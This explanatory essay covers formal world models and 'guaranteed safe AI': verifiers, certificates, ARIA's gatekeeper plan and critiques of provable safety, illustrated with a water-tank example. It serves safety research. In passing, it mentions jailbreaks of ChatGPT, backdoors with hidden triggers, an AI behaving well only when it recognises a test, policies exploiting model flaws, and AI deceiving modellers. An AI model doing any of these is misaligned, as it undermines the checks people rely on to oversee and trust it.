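# Formal world models built by people and AI, and their use in verifying AI in safety-critical systems

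## What a formal world model is and what it is for

A formal world model is a mathematical description of a system's surroundings, precise enough for a program to work out what may follow from an action. Engineers have built these models for decades, mostly for computer hardware, communication protocols and control software, because a good enough model lets them prove that a design never enters a dangerous condition. In the 2020s, some AI researchers proposed using the same method on AI systems that run or advise on power grids, vehicles, medical supply chains and other systems where a mistake can injure people. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) named this family of proposals "guaranteed safe AI".

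A proof that an AI system is safe is a proof about a formal model, so it applies to a real power grid or road only as far as the model matches it. Building an accurate model is difficult and has so far taken a great deal of expert time. This has led to interest in co-construction, in which people and AI agents draft, test, correct and approve a formal model together.

### The parts, on a small example

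Suppose a water tank must always hold between 10 and 100 litres. Each minute, an AI system sets that minute's inflow, from 0 to 5 litres, and customers draw off between 0 and 3 litres. Nobody has supplied probabilities for the demand, so any amount in that range may occur in any minute.

The state of a system is what one needs to know about it at a given moment to work out what can happen next. For the tank, the volume *v* is enough. A transition is a permitted step from one state to the next. If the AI sets an inflow *u* and customers take *d*, the next volume is *v* + *u* − *d*. If the tank holds 50 litres and the inflow is 2, it can hold anything from 49 to 52 litres a minute later. The states and transitions make up the world model.

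This model omits the water's temperature and the customers' names because the safety rule doesn't involve them. According to Dalrymple and colleagues, a world model has to predict the effects of the AI's output in enough detail to express the safety rule of interest. If the rule concerned scalding, the state would have to include temperature.

That rule is the safety specification, a precise statement of which outcomes are acceptable, written in terms of the world model. In this example, it requires 10 ≤ *v* ≤ 100 at every minute. An engineer can check a rule such as "never set the inflow above 5 litres" by looking at the AI's outputs alone. Checking the volume rule requires a model of the tank, because the rule concerns the effects of those outputs.

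A verifier is a program that determines whether a system meets the specification in every case the model allows, or bounds the probability that it does not. Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry (2017), in *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence*, describe the usual setup, in which the verifier takes a model of the system, a model of its environment and the property to check, and returns yes or no. A "no" normally comes with a counterexample, a concrete run that breaks the specification. Suppose the tank starts at 50 litres, customers take 3 litres every minute and the controller keeps the inflow shut. After fourteen minutes the tank is down to 8 litres. That run is a counterexample, and an engineer can read it to see what went wrong.

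Even if demand is measured in whole litres, customers have four choices each minute, so a tester trying to cover every case would face more than 10^36 possible demand histories for a single hour. Model checking, the most widely used technique for systems with finitely many states, explores the states instead of running through the histories one at a time. There are only 91 acceptable whole-litre volumes, each with six possible inflows and four possible demands, which gives 2,184 one-minute steps. A computer can check these almost instantly. If the volume can be any real number, there are infinitely many states, and the verifier has to use algebra or logic to reason about whole ranges of them.

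When some verifiers answer "yes", they also produce a certificate, a mathematical object that shows the specification is met and is easier to check than to find. For the tank, it could be a list of volumes, all between 10 and 100 and including the starting one, such that from each of them the controller's chosen inflow leads to another volume on the list, whatever the customers do. Finding a suitable list may take a long search, but checking it takes only the arithmetic for one simulated minute per volume. This difference matters a good deal when an AI does the searching. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that a proof checker can be a few hundred lines of human-written code, so people need to understand and trust those lines but don't have to read the proof.

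### Probability, nondeterminism and what a proof leaves out

The tank model leaves the demand open between 0 and 3 litres. This is called nondeterminism, which means that a model allows several behaviours without assigning them probabilities. A probabilistic model of the same tank might instead have customers take 0, 1, 2 or 3 litres each minute, independently and with equal probability. An unbroken hour of maximum demand would then have a probability below one in 10^36, and an analyst would ignore it. The nondeterministic model allows that hour, so a proof has to cover it.

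The better choice depends on what anyone knows about the customers. On the first hot Sunday of the year, they may all water their gardens at once. Their draws are then no longer independent, and the tiny probability is wrong because it was calculated by assuming they were. Economists call uncertainty Knightian when nobody can responsibly assign probabilities. Dalrymple and colleagues want world models to handle both Knightian and probabilistic uncertainty. A model can, for instance, allow a set of behaviours for each person, some of them random, and the verifier must then check the specification against every member of the set.

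Nondeterminism also lets a modeller be cautious. If real customers never take more than 2.5 litres, the tank model is a sound over-approximation, meaning that it allows everything the real system can do and possibly more. A proof that no run of such a model breaks the specification therefore holds for the real tank too. But a model can be too cautious. If the modeller allowed demand of up to 6 litres, no controller could pass, because even at full inflow the tank might lose a litre a minute until it ran dry. The verifier would then reject good controllers because of events that never occur.

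All of this is verification, which means showing that a system meets its specification relative to a model. Validation means gathering evidence that the model and the specification fit the real system and what people want. A meter reading of 4 litres in one minute would refute the tank model, although the proof would still be valid. The specification can also be wrong. For example, somebody may have chosen the 10-litre minimum because the old pump drew in air below it, but the new pump needs 15. Computation on the model can't reveal this error, so someone has to read the pump's manual or ask the person who installed it.

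### The other thing called a "world model"

Much of the AI literature uses "world model" to mean a neural network that has learned, often from video, to predict what comes next. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (Physical Intelligence Team at Shanghai AI Laboratory, 2026) traces the idea to Kenneth Craik, who proposed in 1943 that organisms carry working models of their surroundings and test actions on those models before acting. Genie 3, a Google DeepMind system, is a current example that generates an environment frame by frame in response to a user's commands. Dreamer, a family of reinforcement-learning agents, compresses observations into a small internal state and trains its behaviour on predicted futures.

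Such a simulator also takes in an action and returns a consequence, and it covers scenes for which nobody could write the equations. But it does not help with questions about all possible futures. Each run of a video model produces only one plausible future, so no number of runs establishes that the tank cannot drop below 10 litres. A water engineer also cannot read and dispute an assumption such as "demand stays under 3 litres", because whatever the network has learned about demand is spread over its numerical weights.

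Accuracy is also a problem. The Shanghai team report that realistic-looking video often violates physical laws, and that small errors feed back into later predictions and grow. They add that a planner searching inside a flawed model tends to choose plans that exploit the flaws and succeed only in the model. A formal model can be wrong in the same way, and a planner can exploit it just as well. But an expert has some chance of finding the faulty assumption in a formal model beforehand, because somebody had to write it down.

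In *What Today's "World Models" Can and Cannot Tell Us About Safety*, Zou (2026) makes a related complaint from a safety engineering perspective, that learned models usually leave operating assumptions, uncertainty bounds and safety limits outside the model. In her example, a network may learn that collisions are more common in fog, but an engineer certifying a vehicle wants to know how worsening visibility affects its safety. That is a causal question, which correlations in past data may not answer. Dalrymple and colleagues rank ways of modelling the world from 0 to 5 by how much safety they would provide if they worked. They put a trained black-box simulator at level 1, one step above having no model, and causal models fully audited by human experts at level 3.

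This boundary may shift. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes agents that learn a predictive model from experience while building a symbolic abstraction of it that a verifier can use. The paper draws its evidence from separate results, including learned models whose abstraction error researchers can measure. The complete agent remains a proposal, and the Shanghai team still lists turning neural dynamics into verifiable predictions as an open engineering problem.

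### Languages for writing formal models

Formal modellers can choose from many languages, but a few families are common. State machines describe a system as states and permitted steps, as in the tank example. Engineers write them in TLA+, Leslie Lamport's language for software and protocols, or in Event-B, where the modeller starts from a coarse description and proves that each more detailed version conforms to the one before. In discrete-event models, the state changes only when something happens, such as an order arriving or a lorry leaving, which suits warehouses and hospitals. Hybrid automata combine a few distinct modes with equations for smooth change inside each mode, so a tank might have one flow equation for an open valve and another for a closed one. Probabilistic programs look like ordinary code with random draws and describe how likely different histories are. Researchers use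 Scenic, a probabilistic programming language, to describe driving scenarios.

Real installations span these divisions. A power grid has switches that are either open or closed, currents that vary continuously, weather that is best treated as random and, increasingly, neural networks among its controllers. Ammann, in *Safeguarded AI*, the May 2026 thesis of a research programme at Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), argues that committing to any one existing language would limit what the programme could model. She wants a common mathematical foundation in which people can define and combine the specialised languages. Until such a foundation exists, anyone who models a grid has to connect the parts of the model by hand, and can easily make mistakes where they meet.

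### Why hand-built models have stayed narrow

Formal verification had its classic successes with systems that have a well-defined interface to their environment. Seshia and colleagues name device drivers and cache coherence protocols, the rules that keep copies of data consistent inside a computer. For these systems, a loose nondeterministic model of the environment is usually enough. Hand-built models have also worked for aircraft and car controllers whose operating conditions engineers know or can control.

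One obstacle to going further is the labour involved. *Formal Modeling in Software Engineering with LLMs* (Newcomb and Ochoa, 2026), a review of 34 papers, observes that building a faithful model takes substantial expertise in formal methods and is slow even for experts. It also takes knowledge of the domain. To model pharmaceutical supply chains, a team led by the start-up HASH interviewed more than 80 people who work in them, according to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* programme page. Little of what such people know is available in a form that a modeller could copy.

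Human behaviour is even harder to model. Seshia and colleagues doubt that anyone can list all the variables that matter for a car in rush-hour traffic. They also warn that the usual remedy, a nondeterministic model that allows a wide range of behaviour, would produce so many false alarms that verification would be useless. Seven years later, Dalrymple and colleagues, including Seshia, recommended nondeterminism as a way to represent people without claiming to predict them. The two positions are barely compatible. A model in which other drivers may do anything is sound, but no car on the road can be proved safe in it. A useful model has to rule out some behaviour, and someone must then show that real drivers do not behave that way.

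Dalrymple and colleagues concede that fully manual modelling may be impossible for surroundings as complicated as human users, economies or ecosystems. One of their alternatives is to have large language models write the world model as a probabilistic program, which people could read and audit like any other code. They expect predictive accuracy to be a main difficulty. Ammann describes tools that let people and AI agents develop a model together, moving between informal intentions and formal text, and that draw out knowledge people have never written down. For instance, a tank operator may know that the fire brigade fills up there twice a year. If an AI agent showed the operator a few extreme runs of the draft model, the operator might remark that demand can go much higher than 3 litres.

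*Explicit World Models for Reliable Human-Robot Collaboration* (2026), a position paper on robotics, takes the joint building of models further by proposing that people and robots build and maintain an explicit model as they work. The model would give them a shared understanding of what is happening and what each person intends. Such a model must be light enough to update in real time, which leaves less room for detail than a safety engineer might want.

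Co-construction would make drafts easier to produce, but they could still be wrong. In the papers that Newcomb and Ochoa reviewed, language models were generally good at producing and repairing the syntax of formal models but struggled to get their meaning right. A draft of the tank model that allowed customers 3 litres an hour instead of the actual 3 litres a minute would pass every syntax check, and a verifier could then approve a controller that runs the real tank dry. Experts would spend less time writing models and more time checking them, and checking someone else's model may not be easier than writing one.

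## The case for guaranteed safe AI

The idea of having AI systems draft formal world models for people to check is only a few years old, but researchers were already looking for ways to handle the difficulty of modelling the environment. In July 2016, Seshia and colleagues circulated the first version of their paper on verified AI, which listed this difficulty first among five obstacles. They proposed to address it by modelling less. A designer would identify assumptions about the environment that are enough to guarantee the safety specification, favouring those that the system can check while it runs. For a car that must keep a minimum distance from every object, these might concern the speeds of nearby vehicles and how their drivers behave. If an assumption fails on the road, the software can at least detect that the proof no longer applies. Seshia and colleagues had managed to extract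 such assumptions only in simple cases.

### The proposals of 2022 and 2023

In *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI* (2022), Dalrymple proposed a model that would describe the world well enough for people to plan a way through the period in which powerful AI could cause a catastrophe. He separated learning the model, planning with it and acting on the plan, so that no single opaque system did all three. Eric Drexler, whom Dalrymple credits as a forerunner, argues for a similar division of roles in *The Open Agency Model*.

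In Dalrymple's scheme, AI services called modellers would write most of the model, and people would do something closer to code review. Some modellers would look for runs that the current model allows but that people would find very surprising, since these may reveal a mistake. He expected the objection that people are poor at judging formal statements even a few hundred lines long. Part of his answer was that Google has several billion lines of code and at least three people have reviewed each line. This shows that an organisation can review a very large amount of formal text, but programmers can also run their code and watch it fail, which is harder to do with an assumption about the world.

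Dalrymple set out the hypotheses on which the plan depends. The boldest is that a model can be accurate enough for this purpose and still be fully understood by a group of people. He thought that any false hypothesis would be exposed before deployment, so the plan would fail without causing a catastrophe. This is plausible if nobody manages to finish the model, but a finished model with an unnoticed error is more worrying because it can still yield a valid proof. One early commenter on the post pointed out that a system capable of finding a policy that satisfies the theorem also puts adversarial pressure on the theorem. Dalrymple's defence is to verify the policy against a large set of models at once, in the hope that any harmful trick fails in at least one of them. The set must include a model close to reality while remaining narrow enough for some useful policy to pass.

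Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, focus on code and hardware. They want powerful AI to consist of proof-carrying code, software that comes with a machine-checkable proof that it meets a specification. Computer chips would run only such code. Drones, robots and DNA synthesis machines would operate under "provable contracts", in which secure hardware checks that an action complies with a formal rule before the device can carry it out. People would keep control of the specifications, with AI assistance, while AI systems wrote the code and searched for the proofs.

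"Provably Safe Systems: The Only Path to Controllable AGI" argues that provable safety is the only way to control artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most intellectual work. The argument starts from Gödel's completeness theorem, by which any statement true in all models of a set of axioms can be proved from those axioms. A computer has finitely many states, so if no proof of a safety property exists, there must be some way to violate it, which a capable and malicious AI may find.

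This argument is about whether a proof exists, but engineers usually have a system for which nobody has found one. A system could be perfectly safe even if its shortest safety proof amounted to a list of every reachable state, far too long to write down. Tegmark and Omohundro accept that infrastructure could in theory be safe without explicit proofs, but they argue that nobody could be sure of its safety, because an adversary can fake other evidence but not a valid proof of a false claim. That is a good reason to want proofs, but it doesn't establish that anyone can get them for a biology laboratory or a power grid. Their own list of open problems includes bounding the error that arises when engineers treat a physical device as a computation.

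### The definition, and the argument against relying on tests

"Towards Guaranteed Safe AI", a 2024 position paper by Dalrymple and sixteen co-authors, including Seshia, Tegmark and Omohundro, defines a guaranteed safe AI system as one equipped with a quantitative safety guarantee, which a verifier produces from one or more world models and safety specifications. The specification has to encode how much risk society will accept, ideally after collective deliberation. The world model has to cover every potential future effect of the AI that is relevant to the specification, and over-approximate those effects where feasible. The guarantee may be a proof, an upper bound on the probability of a violation, or an estimate that converges on a correct bound as the computation continues. Such an estimate is much weaker than the word "guaranteed" suggests, because it may still be too low when the computation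 stops.

The case for guaranteed safe AI rests on the limits of testing. Before releasing a model, AI developers test it with sets of questions and ask skilled people to provoke it into dangerous behaviour, which is called red-teaming. These methods can show that a problem exists, but finding no problem does little to prove that none exists. ChatGPT was evaluated for months before its release, yet users got round its safeguards within a day. Someone with access to the training process could also plant a backdoor, which makes a model behave badly when it receives a hidden trigger and is cryptographically hard to detect without knowing that trigger.

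Testing can put a limit on an AI system's failure rate, but showing that the rate is very low takes a great deal of testing. If a self-driving car covers a million miles without its test driver having to intervene, Dalrymple and colleagues say that its failure rate is probably below one in a million miles under the same conditions. That is generous, because a car that fails once per million miles on average still has about a 37% chance of covering a million miles without a failure. To be 95% confident that the rate is below one in a million, the company would need about three million miles without a failure. For one in a billion, it would need about three billion. Conditions also change. For example, other drivers may become more aggressive around autonomous cars as they get used to them. A sufficiently capable AI might also recognise a test and behave well only while it lasts.

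I find little to dispute in that as a criticism of testing.

But a guarantee based on a world model depends on assumptions about other drivers too. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that the model at least makes these assumptions explicit, so a regulator can challenge them. They compare AI with bridges. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, but a deeper theory of civil engineering later brought the failure rate below 0.4% per decade. The comparison is encouraging only for systems with a comparably good theory.

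### Levels of world model and specification

The 2024 paper's ranking of world models by safety has six levels in all.

| Level | World model |
|---|---|
| 0 | None; assumptions about the world stay implicit in the training data and the AI system |
| 1 | A trained black-box simulator |
| 2 | A machine-learned generator of probabilistic causal models, which people test by checking that it gives enough credence to human-made models |
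| 3 | Probabilistic causal models, possibly AI-generated, that human experts have fully audited |
| 4 | Models formally verified as sound abstractions of the laws of physics |
| 5 | None; the specification has to hold in every possible world |

Level 5 suits rules that concern only the AI's outputs, such as the limit on the tank's inflow. It doesn't suit the volume rule, which cannot hold in every possible world because in some of them the tank has a hole. Level 4 would take immense computation. It would also need data from outside physics, since whether a molecule is toxic depends on facts about human cells.

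When a large language model writes the world model as a probabilistic program, Dalrymple and colleagues place the result at level 2, 3 or possibly 4, depending on how far people audit it. AI authorship therefore doesn't lower a model's level, which depends almost entirely on the audit. But the definition of level 3 doesn't specify what a full audit involves, or whether it would catch a wrong unit like the one in the draft tank model. The paper also places handmade models at level 4 or 5, which is odd because an engineer who writes down a tank's maximum demand has not derived it from physics.

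A similar scale for safety specifications runs from 0, no specification, to 7, a complete encoding of everything people want in every context. The intuitions of human judges and natural-language rules that a black-box AI interprets are low on the scale. Level 3 covers hand-written formal rules for limited properties, such as the tank's volume rule. Level 5 covers specifications that AI systems assemble from parts and people fully audit.

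### The gatekeeper plan

ARIA took up the approach in its Safeguarded AI programme. Dalrymple published the original programme thesis in February 2024 and later revised it. The original version centres on a gatekeeper, a component that checks an AI system's output against the world model and the specification before letting it take effect.

Under the plan, ARIA's researchers would first adapt a frontier model, one of the most capable general AI models of the day, to draft the world model and the specification with experts in the field. It would extract figures from spreadsheets, engineering drawings and scientific papers, and discuss each component with the experts much as programmers discuss a change to their code. Teams of people would then audit the world model, because every later proof depends on its being correct. Another adapted model would search for proofs, and a formally verified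 checker would accept or reject them. The researchers would also train a frontier model into a controller that is easier to verify.

That controller could run the real system, within agreed bounds and for a limited period, as long as verification succeeded. If verification failed, a backup controller would take over, which would perform less well but meet the specification in a wider variety of situations. A runtime monitor would compare incoming data with the world model and raise an alarm if they diverged. Groups of stakeholders would decide how much risk is acceptable and whether to deploy the system.

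The checker rejects invalid proofs from an untrusted AI, but it doesn't detect false assumptions in a world model the AI has drafted. Human auditors have to find all of those before deployment.

Dalrymple limited the first applications to systems that scientists already understand and can measure, and whose behaviour isn't chaotic. The difficulty should come from the number of parts, as it does in balancing an electricity grid or managing a supply chain.

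### Proving that DNA is harmless

Tegmark and Omohundro illustrated their proposal with the example of a terrorist group that uses AI to design a deadly virus and hires a laboratory to make it. They wrote that, with provably safe infrastructure, the design software would produce only designs that were provably safe for humans, and DNA synthesis machines would not operate without a proof of safety.

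Zac Hatfield-Dodds attacked this example in a talk, *Formal Verification is Overrated*. He maintains Hypothesis, a popular tool for testing programs on randomly generated inputs, and he likes formal verification, but he thinks some of its advocates promise far too much. He estimates that proving a DNA sequence safe for humans would require something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology. Biologists have yet to identify all the genetic material in the human body, and the proof would also involve quantum chemistry.

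In a comment on Ammann's *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025), Omohundro replies that he and Tegmark always meant a biosafety board, not the machine, to determine which sequences are safe. The board would list the permitted sequences, and the proof would establish that the machine can make no others. This is far more feasible, since the formal model has to cover only the machine and the ways someone might tamper with it. But the board would still have to judge each sequence by ordinary scientific means, and a researcher with a new sequence would have to wait for approval.

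The list doesn't answer the objections to the more ambitious versions. One example in the 2024 paper is an AI "bioengineering agent" that can verify that a given sequence's risk of harmful use is below a set bound. Its world model would describe how molecular structure relates to disease, which Hatfield-Dodds says biologists don't know.

Ammann argues that one could guarantee that a virus cannot infect people without simulating a whole body. It would be enough to pair each protein that the virus encodes with each protein on the surface of human cells, and model whether the two could let the virus in. Each calculation would cover a patch of cell membrane with a radius of 100 nanometres. If no pair allows entry, the virus is harmless. This test is a sound over-approximation, but it would also reject some useful gene therapies.

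The reduction is clever, but wrongly clearing a single pair could let a dangerous virus through. It also leaves out poisons that act without entering a cell, although the 2024 example's specification covers toxic chemicals. Ammann would combine the screening with a store of antibodies and a monitoring network, and she concedes that the whole scheme is beyond current capabilities. Hatfield-Dodds's objection therefore applies to a general proof of harmlessness, but not to a machine restricted to an approved list.

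### Competing with general learned systems

Hatfield-Dodds also doubts that developers can replace general AI with explicit, verified software. He expects machine learning to continue to outperform such software at the tasks it does best, so people will keep using it and will still have to deal with its risks.

Tegmark and Omohundro argued that neural networks owe their success to how well they learn. A trained network is only one way to carry out a computation, and ordinary code might do the same job just as fast. In his talk *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark describes a small demonstration with Ziming Liu. They trained a network to add binary numbers, and an automated tool then converted what the network had learned into Python code. They used Dafny, a language for verified programming, to prove that the algorithm adds all numbers correctly, including those outside the training set.

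Addition is a very favourable case, because people already knew a short algorithm for it and could state exactly what a correct answer is. Neither is true of translating a novel. Tegmark and Omohundro themselves worry that an AI able to turn all its knowledge into code might have to be an AGI, and some researchers think that would be too late.

The gatekeeper plan is a better reply because it keeps the learned system and checks what that system does. Ammann largely agrees with Hatfield-Dodds that reasoning about the internal numbers of large AI models is intractable, but her approach doesn't require it. Its competitiveness then depends on how much the checks reduce performance. Dalrymple's thesis set the goal of a controller that beats uncertified ones on both performance and resilience, at first in simulation. Dalrymple and colleagues add that developers could reuse a specification and verification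 methods for later AI systems, which would spread the cost. Some industries already avoid AI because it is unreliable, so a verified controller there would mainly have to beat the existing software.

The trade-off is a narrower scope. Ammann does not think the approach is promising for chatbots, or for problems that depend on what particular individuals do. In a comment on her post, Hatfield-Dodds complains that advocates talk about well-understood, closed domains when they discuss feasibility, but about all near-future AI when they discuss importance. Another commenter asks what fraction of economically valuable work the method could cover. Ammann answers that many narrow applications could add up to wide coverage, and that securing power grids and water supplies would limit the damage a rogue AI could do. This is a reasonable case for the research, but a much weaker claim than that the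 approach is "the only path".

A gatekeeper also does not control an AI that someone runs without it. Hatfield-Dodds points out that a trivial loop can turn a tool that recommends actions into an agent that takes them. To address this, Tegmark and Omohundro propose global standards for hardware that runs only certified code. In a later comment, Omohundro acknowledges that small models on mobile phones may be powerful enough to cause harm, which would make such standards much harder to enforce.

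### Whether AI will help soon enough

All these plans need AI to make formal modelling much faster. In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), Dickson accepts that AI is likely to help with proofs, but argues that many of the greatest difficulties come earlier, in modelling and specification. If only a superintelligent AI can overcome these difficulties, the danger will already be present when the help arrives.

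Ammann expects useful help well before that. She compares the modelling tools she has in mind with the coding assistants that programmers already use. She cites as early evidence WorldCoder, an AI agent that writes a model of its environment as a program. She also points to rapid progress in automated theorem proving, where the success rate on one benchmark had risen from 26% to 63% in a year. She doesn't want to automate the modelling fully, because people would then be exposed to the AI's mistakes or deliberate deception.

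Her evidence is stronger for AI-written proofs than for AI-built models. An AI can practise writing proofs against a checker that marks every attempt right or wrong, using little compute. No such checker exists for a model of a hospital's supply chain, so the AI may not learn that it left something out until a delivery goes missing or a pharmacist has time to review the model.

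## What a proof about a model says about the world

A model can leave something out without undermining a proof. The tank model omits the water's temperature, but this doesn't affect a proof about the volume. Researchers in formal methods have an exact condition for when an omission is harmless, and much of the dispute over guaranteed safe AI is about whether anyone can meet that condition for systems outside a computer.

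### When a proof carries over

A mapping assigns each state of the real system to a state of the model. For the tank, the mapping keeps the volume and ignores everything else. The model is a sound over-approximation if three conditions hold. First, the real system's starting state must map to a possible starting state of the model. Second, whenever the real system can move from one state to another, the model must allow a step between the corresponding states. Third, whenever a model state satisfies the specification, every real state that maps to it must be acceptable too.

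Every run of the real system starts in a state that matches one of the model's permitted starting states, and its first step matches a permitted step. After one minute the real system is therefore still in a state that matches one the model can reach, and the same reasoning applies to every later minute. So every real run has a counterpart among the model's runs, and if no run of the model breaks the specification, no real run does either. *Compositionality of Lyapunov functions via assume-guarantee reasoning* (Capucci and Myers, 2026) states this as a rule of proof. If a map σ takes each state of a system to a state of a model that simulates it, and the model never leaves the set of states φ, then the system never leaves the set of states *s* for which σ(*s*) is in φ, provided that its inputs meet the matching assumptions.

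The model may permit any number of steps that the real system never takes. But if the system takes even one step that the model does not permit, the proof does not cover anything that happens afterwards.

A careful modeller overstates what the customers may do but understates what the controller can do. Suppose the model lets the AI add up to 5 litres a minute, but a worn pump delivers only 2. If the tank holds 10 litres and customers draw 3 in the next minute, the AI requests 3 litres but gets 2. The volume drops to 9 litres, although the model predicts 10.

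Over-approximation also supports only claims that something never happens. If the model's tank fills to 90 litres in some run, that doesn't show that the real tank can reach 90, because the model may allow that run when the real system doesn't.

### The tank, and a pipe that nobody modelled

The tank, with its limits of 10 and 100 litres, an inflow *u* of 0 to 5 litres a minute and a demand of 0 to 3, is simple enough to solve by hand. If it now holds *v* litres, the lowest possible volume a minute later is *v* + *u* − 3 and the highest is *v* + *u*. Both stay within the limits exactly when

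13 − *v* ≤ *u* ≤ 100 − *v*.

At 10 litres, the rule requires the AI to set an inflow of at least 3, and at 100 litres, an inflow of 0. At every volume in between, at least one inflow from 0 to 5 satisfies the rule. Any such inflow keeps the volume between 10 and 100, where the rule can be satisfied again. A controller that obeys the rule therefore keeps the tank safe indefinitely, whatever the customers do. It can still choose to pump when electricity is cheap, as long as it obeys the rule.

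Now suppose that water can run back from a customer's rooftop tank at 1 litre a minute, and that nobody told the modeller. The proof is still valid, because it is about a tank from which customers take between 0 and 3 litres. But if the real tank is full and nobody opens a tap, a litre can run back even though the AI has correctly shut the inflow, and the tank then holds 101 litres.

Widening the model so that the customers' net draw can be anything from −1 to 3 litres makes it sound again, but the verifier then rejects every controller, because the AI cannot remove water. If the tank starts at 50 litres, a steady backflow takes it to 101 litres in 51 minutes even with the inflow shut, and adding water only makes it overflow sooner.

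A drain that removes 1 litre a minute restores the guarantee. The tank then loses between 0 and 4 litres a minute, and any inflow from 14 − *v* to 100 − *v* is safe. When the tank holds 10 litres, this requires an inflow of at least 4 litres a minute, which the pump can supply. The drain wastes 1,440 litres of water a day to guard against a backflow that may happen twice a year. A valve that opened only when the tank was nearly full would waste less, but valves can stick, so the model would have to include that possibility.

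The other option is to find out more about the backflow. Suppose a plumber establishes that it lasts at most ten minutes at a time, and that customers always draw at least 10 litres between episodes. Then the tank needs no drain as long as it is never filled above 90 litres. But the guarantee now depends on these two additional facts, and one of them may stop being true when the neighbours go on holiday. In general, a cautious model means adding equipment or accepting lower performance. Making the model less cautious takes investigation, and every finding adds an assumption that could be wrong.

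### How often the model may be wrong

Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple formula for model error. Suppose a verifier has proved that a controller is safe in the model for *n* steps, and that at each step the model is wrong with probability at most ε. Then the controller is safe in the real world with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ, because the proof applies whenever the model is right at every step, and the chance of that is at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. This bound requires ε to be an upper bound on the probability of an error at each step given that the model has been right so far. Without that condition, only the weaker bound 1 − *n*ε is guaranteed.

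The tank takes one step a minute, or 525,600 a year. For each value of ε, the table shows the formula's result and how long someone would have to watch the tank, without once seeing it depart from the model, to be 95% confident in that value.

| ε, per minute | Safe for a day, at least | Safe for a year, at least | Observation needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| One in a million | 99.86% | 59% | 5.7 years |
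| One in 100 million | 99.998% | 99.48% | 570 years |
| One in a billion | 99.9998% | 99.95% | 5,700 years |

An error rate of one in a million per minute gives a two-in-five chance that the guarantee fails within a year. A rate of one in a billion is good enough for many purposes, but confirming it would take about 3 billion minutes of observation. A company with 5,700 identical tanks could collect that much data in a year if errors at different tanks were independent, but a heatwave would affect all the tanks on the same afternoon.

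A figure that low has to come from understanding the mechanism. If the only outlet is a pipe that cannot carry more than 3 litres a minute, the pipe's capacity is far better evidence for the limit on demand than any number of Sundays without incident.

The formula suits errors that come and go, such as a meter that occasionally drops a reading. But if the rooftop tank is connected, the model is wrong all year. An engineer who sees a 2% chance of some unknown connection can claim at most 98% confidence from the proof, even for a single day. A shorter period helps with errors that come and go, as the table shows. But renewing a one-day guarantee every morning for a year brings the figure for a one-in-a-million error rate back to 59%, unless the morning check can also detect that the model has become wrong.

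The value of ε must also hold for the actions that the AI chooses. Suppose human operators kept the tank at about 50 litres for twenty years. Their records would contain no overflow, and an analyst might conclude that the model was nearly perfect. An AI that saved money by filling the tank to the top every night, when electricity is cheap, could cause an overflow within a week.

Tom Dietterich, a machine-learning researcher whom Ammann quotes, argues that nobody can prove safety in an open world, because the proof would need a perfect measure of what one doesn't know. The formula doesn't require a perfect measure, since an ε that is too high still gives a valid bound. But somebody has to be confident that ε isn't too low, and the original tank model contains no evidence of a rooftop tank.

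### Sets of probabilities, and people

Some of this uncertainty can go into the model itself. In Dalrymple and colleagues' formal definition, a world model takes a state and an action and returns a set of probability distributions over what happens next, which mathematicians call imprecise probability. The model is an ordinary probabilistic one if the set has one member, and nondeterministic if the set contains every distribution over a range of outcomes. Most real knowledge falls between these two cases.

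Suppose the inflow pump has at most a 1% chance of failing in any given minute, and the AI adds 3 litres every minute the pump works. The tank starts with 20 litres. Nobody has probabilities for the demand, so the verifier assumes that customers take the maximum of 3 litres every minute. The tank can then drop below 10 litres within four minutes only if the pump fails in all four. If the 1% limit applies in every minute regardless of what happened before, the probability of this is at most 0.01⁴, or one in 100 million.

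But a pump that has failed usually stays failed. If nobody knows how long a repair takes, the modeller can let the probability of another failure after the first be anything from 0 to 1. The bound then rises from one in 100 million to one in 100. The increase comes entirely from dropping the assumption that failures are independent, which is easy to make without noticing.

The sets of behaviours that Dalrymple and colleagues would use to represent people work in the same way. They suit the tank because the pipe limits how much water customers can draw, so the modeller doesn't need to know why anyone turns on a tap. Models of people's decisions rarely include a physical limit like this, so the modeller has to use psychology or data on past behaviour to justify ruling out some behaviour.

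Ammann has doubts about problems that depend on individuals, but not where something like the law of large numbers smooths out their actions. A water company, for instance, can predict the total demand of 100,000 households much better than that of one. But the prediction relies on the households acting more or less independently, and an AI that sends them all the same advice about when to run the washing machine could remove that independence.

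### Joining models of parts

Real infrastructure has many parts, and each one multiplies the number of possible states. Twenty tanks, each with 91 possible whole-litre volumes, have more than 10³⁹ combined states, too many for any verifier to check one by one. Engineers would rather verify each tank separately and then combine the results.

The standard method is assume-guarantee reasoning, which the computer scientist Amir Pnueli introduced in the 1980s. Capucci and Myers, whose work ARIA funds, give it a general mathematical form. In the basic case, each part has a state, an output that depends only on its present state, and an update rule that takes the present state and an input to the next state. The certificate for a part names a set of acceptable states, an assumption about its inputs and a guarantee about its outputs. It has to show two things:

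- from an acceptable state, any input that meets the assumption leads to another acceptable state;
- in an acceptable state, the output meets the guarantee.

Joining the parts then requires two checks. The parts' guarantees, together with any assumptions about the outside world, must imply every part's assumption. The parts' guarantees must also imply the guarantee wanted for the whole system. If both hold, the combined system has a certificate, and nobody has to search its combined states.

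Suppose a treatment works supplies the tank. The AI can keep the tank safe by asking for 3 litres whenever the volume is below 13 and for nothing otherwise, so the tank's certificate only has to assume that up to 3 litres a minute will arrive on request. If the works guarantees 4 litres a minute as long as the river is high enough, it meets this assumption, and the whole system is safe under the same condition. If the works guarantees only 2 litres, the proofs for both parts may be correct, but together they don't prove that the whole system is safe.

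The connections can also run in a loop. If the works needs water from the tank to flush its filters, then the tank is safe only if the works is, and the works is safe only if the tank is. The apparent circularity does no harm here because each output depends only on the present state. If both parts start in acceptable states, their outputs meet their guarantees, so both parts receive acceptable inputs and are in acceptable states one step later. The same argument then applies to each following step.

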